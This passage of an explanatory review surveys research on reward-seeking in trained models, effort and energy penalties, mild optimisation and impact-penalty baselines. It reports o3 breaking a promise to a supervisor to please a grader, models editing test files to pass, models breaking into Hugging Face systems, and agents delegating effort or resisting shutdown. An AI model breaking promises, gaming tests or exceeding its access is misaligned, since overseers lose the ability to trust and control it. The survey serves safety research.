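In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents for some copies of the model, the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty. In the documents for other copies, these preferences were reversed.

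| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A perfect reward maximiser with firm beliefs would never break its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty, and would always break it in the other condition. The late snapshot comes much closer to this than the early one. Before the late snapshot read any of the documents, it already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

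Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the exploit-trained gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The exploit-trained version of Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

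The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Changing quotation marks involves no trade-off for the model, so those results show which authority it follows but little about how far it would go to do so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had cautioned that a null result on a new model could reflect poorly tuned documents, but this one still counts against assuming that all such training produces reward-seeking. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, nevertheless considers current models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

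Meinke's main example is an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took over an internal computing cluster used for evaluations. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded those actions, so the models must have worked them out in pursuit of a high score. A collection of habits would be less likely to produce such a novel plan.

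### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training strengthens a habit that works in just one environment only when the model trains there. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training updates evenly among 100 environments. Only 100 updates can reinforce a trick specific to one environment, while all 10,000 may reinforce working out what the grader rewards. With a single environment, all 10,000 could reinforce the trick too.

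Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a general mathematical account of this. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

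*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. These results give a reason why Turner's argument could hold for an agent trained on one game but fail for a language model trained on thousands of tasks.

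A trained model's goal may still not be exactly reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other goals close to reward are at least as plausible. A model might, for instance, pursue whatever leads developers to deploy it. Training would favour both goals as long as they led to the same actions, but models with different goals could behave differently afterwards.

### What limits complexity

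Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula borrowed from population genetics. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and scores g more than the alternative. Its log-odds L then change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a learning constant. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts gains about 250 times as fast as an equally rewarding one that appears in one attempt in a thousand, and one that never appears does not grow at all. The developers fitted the constant to a single run and compared the formula's predictions with results from 318 runs. Combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its reward advantage predicted the outcome better than the starting frequency alone.

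Other work also finds that the strategies a model has before reinforcement learning matter. In the experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught the model to use different strategies from its pretraining for different problems. Learning which strategy to use sometimes contributed more than improving the strategies. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should influence which behaviours a model tries, since the reward function never evaluates behaviours the model doesn't try.

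This limit weakens as models become more capable. A better model tries elaborate strategies more often, which raises π and lets those strategies spread. A model that has learned to reason about its grader can also, during a task, devise a plan that training never reinforced, as Meinke believes happened at Hugging Face.

Developers can also penalise length by subtracting a little reward for each extra word or step. The penalty still applies to a more capable model, but it doesn't rule out an exploit that gains more reward than the penalty removes. If the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 extra words and an exploit raises the chance of earning a reward of 1 from 0.6 to 0.9, the exploit increases expected reward as long as it adds fewer than 30,000 words. A capable model may also need fewer words for the same exploit.

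Neural networks may have a bias towards simple solutions as well. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives one from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. In that theory, learning favours a family of solutions when the following total is low:

n · (regret) + C · log n

Here n is the amount of experience, regret is how far the policy falls short of the best possible reward, and C measures the policy's complexity. Suppose a simple policy has regret 0.10 and complexity 10, and a complicated one has regret 0.05 and complexity 50. The simple policy is favoured until n reaches about 7,100, and the complicated one after that, because n grows much faster than its logarithm. The paper reports such jumps in a small grid world, where regret fell sharply as complexity rose. The bias towards simplicity therefore delays complicated policies but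 does not rule them out, and the delay is longer when the gain in reward is smaller.

A simple policy can also produce complicated plans. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible partly because it is a simple goal. A network might store "find out what the grader checks and satisfy it" more compactly than a separate habit for each of a thousand tasks. A capable model following that rule could still carry out a long series of steps.

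## Penalising effort, energy and planning

A designer who doesn't trust training to favour modest plans can penalise the agent's effort directly. Control engineers have done this for decades with the control cost, the oldest form of effort penalty.

### Control cost

The linear quadratic regulator is a standard method for steering a machine towards a target. *LQR*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, gives the cost of each time step as

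c(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The state x records how far the machine is from its target, and the control u is what the motors do. The matrices Q and R set how heavily to penalise each kind of error and effort, respectively. Q can ignore some errors. If the task is to balance a pole on a cart, for example, the designer may not care where the cart is. R has to penalise every control, because otherwise the controller could use unlimited effort.

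The trade-off is easier to see with one number for the state and one for the control. Suppose a push u changes an error x to x + u, and the reward is

−(x + u)² − ρu²

where ρ is the price of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives −2(x + u) − 2ρu = 0, so the best push is u = −x/(1 + ρ). For x = 10 and ρ = 0.25, the best push is −8, which leaves an error of 2. A push of −10 would remove the remaining error penalty of 4 but raise the effort charge from 16 to 25. The charge therefore discourages the last small improvements, which are what draw a maximiser into elaborate plans. If the price is too high, the machine hardly works at all. At ρ = 9, the best push is only −1.

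Penalising the size of each control action does not guarantee smooth movement. In the 1970s, engineers criticised these regulators for producing stiff, rapidly changing commands that set off motions their models had left out. One remedy was to penalise changes in the control from one step to the next.

### Robots that pay for energy

According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning also tends to exploit rapidly varying signals to earn high task rewards, which makes robots jitter. The usual fix for walking robots is to subtract reward for changes between successive actions.

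Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that jitter wears out parts and wastes energy. They added this term to the quantity that training minimises:

(k/K) · λ · E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²

Here μ(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s, s′ is the next state, and k is the number of training steps taken so far, out of a total of K. The penalty therefore starts at zero and reaches full strength λ only at the end of training. It was tested on five simulated tasks with two learning algorithms. In all ten combinations, agents trained with the penalty moved more smoothly and earned at least as much task reward, on average, as agents trained without it.

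Energy penalties can change a robot's gait. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for moving at a commanded speed and penalised the mechanical power of its joints, the sum of |torque × joint speed|. Without the penalty, the robot learned to bound. With it, the robot learned to trot, which earlier research had found to be the efficient gait at those speeds, although the reward did not specify trotting. The trotting robot used 76 per cent less energy over the same distance on flat ground, but the hardest terrain it mastered was somewhat easier. On a physical robot, the trotting policy completed a course of two platforms and a ramp in four of five attempts, while the bounding policy failed all five.

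The energy penalty did not keep the robot within its mechanical limits. Kordos and colleagues enforced those separately, by cutting the robot's reward for the rest of the attempt when a joint exceeded its permitted torque, speed or acceleration. Without this rule, the robot exceeded its most frequently broken limit in 53.4 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.5 per cent with the rule. The robot without the rule had learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator, and it used more energy than the robot with the rule but no energy penalty.

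Designers have to decide which kinds of effort to penalise. A penalty based on |torque × joint speed| penalises a leg as much for absorbing energy as for pushing off. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a walking humanoid that is penalised only for positive mechanical work, because absorbing energy helps to stabilise the robot.

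A robot can also save energy by standing still. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied rewards of the form

(1 − w) · task reward + w · behaviour reward

where the behaviour reward favours low effort and smooth movement. At w = 0.25, simulated robots trained on this mixture from the start succeeded in 62.1 per cent of attempts at four manipulation tasks. Robots that first learned the task alone, and only then faced the full mixture, succeeded in 97.6 per cent. Both groups ended up with the same reward function, so the penalty had not made the tasks unprofitable. It had discouraged the early experiments through which a robot discovers how to do them.

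Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, replaced the charge with an energy budget. Their algorithm works with the quantity

J_R − λ(J_C − b)

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected energy use and b is the budget. Training raises λ, the price of energy, when the robot exceeds the budget and lowers it when the robot has energy to spare. The designer chooses b, which has a physical meaning, instead of guessing a weight and waiting hours or days to see its effect. Their small humanoid walked on less than half the energy used by one trained with ordinary reward penalties.

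### The principle of least action

The idea of doing a job with the least effort resembles a well-known principle of physics, but mostly in name. In classical mechanics, the action of a moving object is

S = ∫ (T − V) dt

where T is its kinetic energy and V its potential energy. Fix where the object starts, where it ends and how long it takes. The path it follows is one for which any slight alteration leaves S unchanged to first order. Such a path often has the least action of all, but not always. A bead sliding freely on a sphere can go from one point to another by the short arc or the long arc of a great circle. Both paths satisfy the principle, though only the short one has the least action.

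In the principle of least action, action is energy multiplied by time, not exertion or the number of things done. The principle is another way of writing Newton's laws, and a ball follows its path without comparing it with others. An effort penalty, by contrast, is a preference that a designer adds, and the agent will exert more effort when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

*The Reward Function and the Least Cost Principle for Gravitation* (Moreno-Bote, 2026) draws a closer parallel, in which particles move as if to minimise a running total of ½m × (acceleration)², minus a reward, with later moments counting for less. The acceleration term works like a control cost. If the reward is zero, every particle moves in a straight line at constant speed. For gravity, Moreno-Bote infers a reward that favours fast relative motion and nearly circular orbits. But the method starts from the known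 force and works backwards to a reward that makes the resulting motion optimal. It can do the same for electrical and other forces, so it is not evidence that motion in nature minimises effort.

### Proposals for a lazy AI

People keep their projects small partly because they get tired. Nielsen (2026), in *The peril of laziness lost*, quotes the software engineer Bryan Cantrill on large language models (LLMs): "Work costs nothing to an LLM". Cantrill expects these models, if left unchecked, to make software larger instead of better.

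Henage (2022), in *Laziness in AI*, proposed deliberately making an AI lazy. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, yet most people never try to take over the world. Henage attributed this to laziness and suggested harsh penalties for hard work, especially immediate hard work. For example, half of the AI's utility could depend on staying below a threshold of work during the next hour, a quarter on the hour after that, and so on. After three hours below the threshold, the AI would have secured 87.5 per cent of its utility. The AI would also have a reason to postpone hard work, because exceeding the threshold in the tenth hour would put less than a thousandth of its utility at risk.

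In the comments, Thomas Kwa pointed to existing research on measuring impact. Jon Garcia replied that Henage wanted to limit how hard the AI works, not how much it changes the world, and suggested two ways to do this. One was for the AI to predict how many joules each goal would take and skip those that need too many. An AI that likes to see people smile could speak kindly to everyone or wire up their facial muscles, and Garcia expected it to choose kind words because they need much less energy. This method avoids harm here only because the harmful plan uses more energy.

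Garcia also suggested penalising the computation the AI spends on planning. The AI would then prefer plans it could work out quickly, which people might also find easier to understand and respond to. Garrett Baker objected that a lazy AI couldn't do anything particularly complex or clever, and that developers would still have to make a trained system adopt the goal they intended.

### How large the charge must be

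The cauldron agent from earlier gained 0.0009 in expected reward by building a workforce instead of pouring four buckets. Suppose the workforce adds 1,000 steps to the plan. A penalty per step will deter the agent from building it if the penalty exceeds 0.0009/1,000, or 0.0000009. If the four-bucket plan takes 40 steps and succeeds with probability 0.999, the agent will still carry it out as long as the penalty is below about 0.025 per step. Any penalty between these two figures works, so the designer can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

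According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if, for every outcome it could expect, there were a better one that took one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. Penalising energy use makes this condition false once the penalty for an extra erg exceeds the benefit.

The minimum penalty per step needed to deter the agent rises with the value of the task. If a full cauldron is worth 10,000 instead of 1, the workforce adds 9 to the expected reward, and the penalty must exceed 0.009 per step. A penalty of 0.001 was more than enough for the original task but would no longer deter the agent. The penalty must also be higher if the extra effort makes success much more likely, just as an exploit with a large enough reward could outweigh the length penalty described earlier. An effort penalty therefore works best against elaborate plans that achieve almost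 nothing extra.

### Charging for thought

A penalty on computation can limit the search for a plan as well as the plan itself. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers an agent whose own computer is part of the world it acts on, and whose goals include using little computing power. The agent must therefore weigh the benefit of further search against the computing power that search would use. It can maximise its expected utility and still search only moderately hard.

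Suppose the agent decides in advance how many plans to examine, and each plan's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of n plans is then worth n/(n + 1) on average, and examining one more adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

| Charge per plan examined | Plans examined | Average value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 0.999 |

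The agent stops searching because each further plan it examines adds less gain, while the penalty per plan stays the same. But the penalty has to be adjusted as technology improves. If it is based on the cost of computing, and computing becomes 100 times cheaper, the agent will examine about ten times as many plans. A more capable agent may also find a drastic plan among the first nine it examines.

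Penalising the complexity of the finished plan requires a definition of complexity. One option is to count the plan's steps, but the total depends on what counts as one step, since running a program can be a single step or a million. Another is to use the plan's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, but no algorithm can calculate this length for every plan. Switching to another programming language can also change the length by up to a fixed amount, which may be larger than the difference between the two plans being compared.

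Even with a perfect measure of plan length, a penalty on length would favour some careless plans. "Keep pouring" is shorter than "pour until the water is two centimetres from the rim, then stop". Precautions and exceptions usually make a plan longer, so the penalty tends to discourage them. A designer could instead measure how much information it takes to single out the plan from those a trusted person might follow, but that limits how far the agent optimises, regardless of how much effort the plan takes.

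Yudkowsky's minimality principle concerns the kind of thinking an AI does rather than the amount. Arbital's *Minimality principle* assumes that even slightly more powerful AI systems are slightly more dangerous. It argues that the developers of the first sufficiently advanced AI should choose the least dangerous plan for preventing later AIs from destroying the world. This is the plan that requires "the least dangerous cognition", even if another plan involves fewer physical actions that look risky.

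An agent might fill the cauldron by sending one cleverly worded message that persuades somebody else to carry the water. This takes far less physical work than carrying four buckets, but the agent has to think about how to influence people. The minimality principle would favour carrying the buckets.

Arbital gives the example of an AI asking how to achieve a goal using strategies from every domain. Developers could confine routine searches to a single domain, and have the AI ask permission before each wider search and let its operators check the results before it proceeds. This requires developers to recognise a dangerous kind of thought when it occurs. Penalising computation is a poor substitute, because calculating the stresses in a bridge may take much more computation than thinking of a way to deceive an operator.

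### When the easiest plan does the most damage

Garcia described effort and impact as "very tightly linked", but reducing one can increase the other. Suppose the robot with the box gets 50 for delivering it and loses 1 for each step. A six-step route through the vase returns 44 and an eight-step route around it returns 42, so the effort penalty makes the robot break the vase.

Changing the charge doesn't help, because at a charge of c per step, the route through the vase returns 2c more than the route around it. Once c exceeds about 8.3, neither route is worth taking, so the vase survives but the box stays where it is. At the original charge of 1 per step, an impact penalty of more than 2 for breaking the vase would make the robot go around the vase.

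Walking robots face a mild form of this conflict. Kordos and colleagues note that economical motion favours lifting the feet as little as possible, but obstacles require more clearance. Their robot raised its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. It could adjust because it had a map of the terrain. Without the map, it coped only with much easier terrain and held one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles.

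Small actions can also have enormous effects. A one-line command can erase a company's records, whereas backing them up first takes longer. The agent Weld and Etzioni imagined, which freed disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, would still delete them under an effort penalty. Preserving things often takes work, such as checking what a file contains or putting furniture back. An impact penalty alone, however, doesn't limit effort. Arbital points out that an agent with only this penalty would try as hard as possible to reduce its impact, however little was left to reduce.

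### Getting someone else to do the work

An agent penalised for effort can also delegate. Suppose the cauldron agent loses 0.00001 of reward for each of its own steps. Carrying out the workforce's 1,000 steps itself would incur a penalty of 0.01, which is more than the 0.0009 it would gain. But if it can write a program in 20 steps that directs the helpers, the penalty is only 0.0002, which is less than the gain. Energy penalties of the kind used on walking robots can be avoided in the same way, because they add up the power of the robot's own joints and omit anything the robot sets in motion.

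*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes its main objection by analogy with a very lazy person, who would have every reason to create a hard-working servant if they saw a good chance. A related page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI might "cure" its own laziness if it found a way that took little enough effort.

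*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* also argues that laziness becomes less of a safeguard as an agent becomes more capable, because the same effort achieves more. For example, most people who say they have no great ambitions would still consider wiping out malaria if a trustworthy genie offered to do it. The page predicts that penalising an AI in training for doing too much would produce only a "surface patch" that would fail in a superintelligence. Its main reason is that "push on reality" is a simpler and more stable rule for planning than "push a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder". No experiment has tested this prediction. Energy penalties do shape a walking robot's entire gait, but such a robot cannot build another robot that works harder.

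Arbital suggests that an agent's helpers should count towards its total. Building a second AI that optimises without restraint would then break the limit, but building one with the same limit might not. If this rule were applied to energy, the agent would be penalised for all the energy that people and machines used as a result of its actions. To calculate that penalty, the designer would have to know how much energy those people and machines would have used anyway.

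## Choosing what the agent's effects are compared with

To penalise an agent for its effects, a designer has to decide what the world would have been like otherwise, which is the baseline b in the general formula. For the robot with the box, the baseline could be the room as the robot found it or the room as it would be if the robot had stood still. These are the same because nothing else in the room moves. The two baselines differ when people, machines or the weather also change things.

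### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent begins. Some safe exploration methods use it by training an agent to stay able to return to its starting point. This baseline works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes that people make. This gives it a reason to prevent those changes, a behaviour called interference.

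Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a simulated sushi restaurant laid out as a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether it leaves the dish alone or takes it off the belt. Once the customer eats the dish, it can't be restored, so an agent that has to keep the restaurant as it was has a reason to take the dish away first.

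A later paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gives a formal test for this incentive. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the reward or penalty for side effects remains. Let W_π(s₀) be the total that the agent then expects from the starting state under policy π, and let π′ be a default policy such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if, for some policy π,

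W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

Such an agent has a reason to act even when it has no task.

Their smallest example has two states. By default the world passes from state 0 to state 1 and can't go back, as when somebody eats a dish, but the agent can block the change. The agent gets its side-effect reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, which are to reach state 0 (with probability F₀) or state 1 (with probability F₁). Blocking keeps both states within reach and delays arrival in state 1 by one step, so it brings more reward whenever F₀ > (1 − γ) · F₁. With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless the task of reaching state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching state 0.

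### The world without the agent's actions

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the restaurant example, the customer would have eaten the dish in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that a version of this comparison removes the interference incentive in any deterministic environment, where chance plays no part. Their agent gets credit for a possible future task only as far as an idle agent could also have done it, so it gets none for preserving options that would have vanished anyway. The comparison reduced interference with the sushi from once per episode to zero, and from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05 when they used a neural network to estimate the reward.

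The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. In another of the 2018 experiments, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

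Suppose the agent rescues the vase on the third of the episode's 20 steps and receives a penalty of 1 for each later step spent away from the baseline. Leaving the vase in safety brings a total penalty of 17. By putting it back, the agent avoids most of that penalty and keeps the reward of 50 it has already earned.

Offsetting may do more harm as time passes. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that other people may have made decisions that depend on what the agent did. If a robot put up a shelf last year and its owners have since filled it with books, taking the shelf down restores the baseline but leaves the owners without the shelf they now use.

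### One step at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. Lindner and colleagues credit it to Turner and two co-authors. The baseline is recalculated at every step from the agent's previous state, so the agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes it. An agent that rescues the vase receives a penalty of 1 and a reward of 50 on the same step. On the next step the rescued vase is already part of the baseline, so putting it back would not reduce the agent's penalty.

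Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines on both conveyor belts. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a), one for each state and action, and updates them as it learns. Each agent trained for 9,000 episodes, taking random actions less and less often, and then ran for 1,000 episodes without any. The researchers paired each baseline with several deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, while relative reachability and attainable utility compare what the agent can still reach or achieve with what it could from the baseline state. Performance was scored on a measure hidden from the agent, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for interference or offsetting. For each pairing, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that performed best, and averaged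 the results over 20 random seeds.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility caused interference | No failures |
| Inaction | No failures | Most measures caused offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | No failures | No failures |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. The researchers kept the best result from eight penalty strengths, so a score of 0 means that even the weakest penalty produced the failure. Neither environment deducted reward for moving, and nothing else in the reward discouraged the agent from taking the sushi or returning the vase.

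The deviation measure sometimes hid a fault in the baseline. In the restaurant, unreachability did not cause interference, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1 and did not affect the agent's choices. With the vase, offsetting disappeared when the measure counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for the rescue and could not reduce its penalty by undoing it. One version of attainable utility gave an unclear result. It avoided offsetting some of the time, probably because training had not settled.

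The researchers built these grids to expose particular failures and gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op. The results show that the incentives exist and that a simple learner finds them, but not how often a robot in a real restaurant would encounter them.

### Effects that arrive later

Comparing only the present state with the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, the agent isn't penalised for breaking it, because the vase was already falling in the previous state and would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step.

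An inaction rollout closes this gap by looking ahead. The agent predicts what would happen if it took only no-ops from now on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. In the first of these futures the vase smashes, and in the second it is still on the windowsill. For unreachability, Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every later step:

penalty = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · d(s₍ₜ₊ₖ₎, s′₍ₜ₊ₖ₎)

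Here s₍ₜ₊ₖ₎ and s′₍ₜ₊ₖ₎ are the states after k no-ops from the actual state and the baseline state, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the other measures, the method averages the values along each future before taking the difference. Suppose γ is 0.9 and d is 1 once the vase has broken and 0 until then. A vase that breaks after two steps adds a penalty of 0.9², or 0.81. One that breaks after 20 steps adds only about 0.12, because the discount shrinks the penalty for later damage. The earlier method of Turner and co-authors compared the two futures at a single later moment, so it missed whatever happened after that.

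Rollouts need a model that can predict the results of inaction from any state. They also assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that this assumption prevents an agent considering a jump from planning its landing, so the agent may be penalised for a fall that would never happen. They suggest predicting the future under a different policy, such as the one the agent is following.

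### The open door

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to clean up after itself. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. The wind will then knock over a vase inside the house unless the agent closes the door behind it.

Suppose the penalty for the expected breakage is 2. When the agent opens the door, the rollout simulates it standing still while the wind blows in, so the agent receives the penalty of 2. On the next step the door is already open, and the broken vase is now the default outcome. Walking away adds no further penalty, and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier one. Closing it takes an extra step and delays the reward for reaching the store, so the agent leaves it open. If the deviation measure penalises changes in either direction, the agent may even be penalised for closing the door, because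 doing so saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. If the agent had never acted, it would still be at home with the door shut and the vase intact, so it can reduce its penalty by closing the door. For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode, whereas the 2018 paper favoured the stepwise version.

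Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, and nobody wanted the draught. Saving the vase from the conveyor belt was the purpose of the task. A baseline alone can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about what the task was for.

Krakovna and colleagues propose putting that information into the task reward. The agent would receive a reward in every state in which the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for taking it off the belt. If the reward for an intact vase is 3 per step and the penalty for deviating from the baseline is 1 per step, the agent gains 2 per step by leaving the vase off the belt. The proposal relies on designers specifying the result the task should produce, which is the part of the reward they tend to get right.

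Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward bit by bit. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could reverse anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. In the vase example, the goal is to get the vase off the belt, and the consequence is that it stays whole. This method requires a graph of the agent's surroundings and a task with a definite goal, and they leave other tasks as an open problem. A cruder option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent collects a task reward, so that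 the rescued vase becomes part of the new baseline. That works only if the agent receives rewards for completing parts of the task, not as encouragement along the way.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so a stepwise baseline compares the effects of each action with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a self-driving car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Lindner and colleagues point out that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, because the baseline then includes a crash from the first bend onwards.

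They conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues instead take the baseline to be what happens by default, even if that is bad, and use it only to filter out events that the agent did not cause. If a customer eats the sushi while a robot stands idle, the robot isn't responsible. This view works for an agent that has not yet taken charge of anything. But once a system is steering a car, the default of doing nothing is no longer harmless. If it lets go of the wheel and the car crashes as a result, people will hold it responsible.

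A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but a designer would have to write that policy, and it would be useless for a cleaning robot. The no-op was appealing because a designer could use it for any task without knowing much about the task. Lindner and colleagues consider finding safe baselines for continuous control an unsolved problem that designers must solve before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

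### A world in which the AI was never switched on

Inaction baselines also work poorly in chaotic surroundings, where tiny disturbances grow. If an agent's movements alter next month's weather, the actual world will differ from the predicted baseline in countless ways, whatever the agent does. The penalty for ordinary actions may then be so large that the agent does nothing. A more accurate physics model makes this worse because it predicts more of the differences.

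Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead of single predicted worlds. They keep the unreliable wire from Armstrong's 2012 proposal, but the signal along it now switches the AI on. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has low impact if the world given X is likely to be much the same as the world given ¬X. The designers can make X almost certain, because the probability of a future given ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is.

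As in 2012, a long list of unrelated quantities describes the world, perhaps billions of them, including the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match. The AI only has to estimate them. The designers must leave out anything tied directly to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but could include the consumption of the whole county. With V_w for the list of values in world w, one version of the penalty is

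R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For example, a single quantity could be whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher on a given day. If the probability that it does is 0.52 without the AI and 0.53 with it, R is 0.01. If the AI takes control of the exchange and guarantees a rise, R is 0.48.

This treatment does not penalise the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. A comparison with the single world in which the AI stayed off would count the change of government as an effect of the AI. But beforehand, Alice was about as likely to win whether or not the AI was on, so R hardly changes. An AI that set out to elect Alice would raise her probability of winning and be penalised for it.

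The formula has a weakness when there are many possible worlds. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to be any of 1,000 kinds of world, and with the AI it is equally likely to be any of 1,000 entirely different kinds. R, the largest change in any single probability, is only 0.001, although the AI has changed the future completely. Adding up the differences would give 2, the highest possible total. With billions of quantities there are vastly more than 1,000 possible worlds, so the choice of formula matters a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein present the maximum as one option and mention that softer versions might work.

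They also offer definitions that don't rely on such a list. Under one, knowing whether a low-impact AI had been switched on should help a forecaster no more than knowing many other facts. Another is based on how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps 50 years later, to work out whether the AI had ever run. For example, a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace in any record probably had little effect on the present.

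The inaction baseline still has difficulties even with the wire. If the signal fails, the designers will probably notice and try again, so the world given ¬X may soon contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on. Useful work would also count as impact, because a world in which the AI has visibly helped somebody differs from one in which it never ran. They propose comparing only worlds in which the help succeeded. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and a random process picks one instead if the AI is off. The designers then compare the world in which the AI picked the best performer with the world in which the random process happened to pick it. The owner grows rich in both, so the profit does not count as impact, but anything else the AI did to bring it about would. Several AIs could still have a large combined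 effect even if each one counts as harmless.

In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method that compared probabilities in this way, and recommended developing one. But Krakovna and colleagues give a reason for caution. If a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time, the agent should leave the person alone in those cases and leave the vase alone in the other 90 per cent. But if the designer records only how often the vase breaks, an agent could match the baseline by stopping the person every time and breaking the vase itself just as often. Recording whether the person came in would reveal this, but the designer would have to think of recording it. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the agent's result with what would have happened on that particular occasion. They could do this in a simulation by replaying the same random numbers, but they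 don't know how to do it anywhere else.

### Matching the baseline to the task

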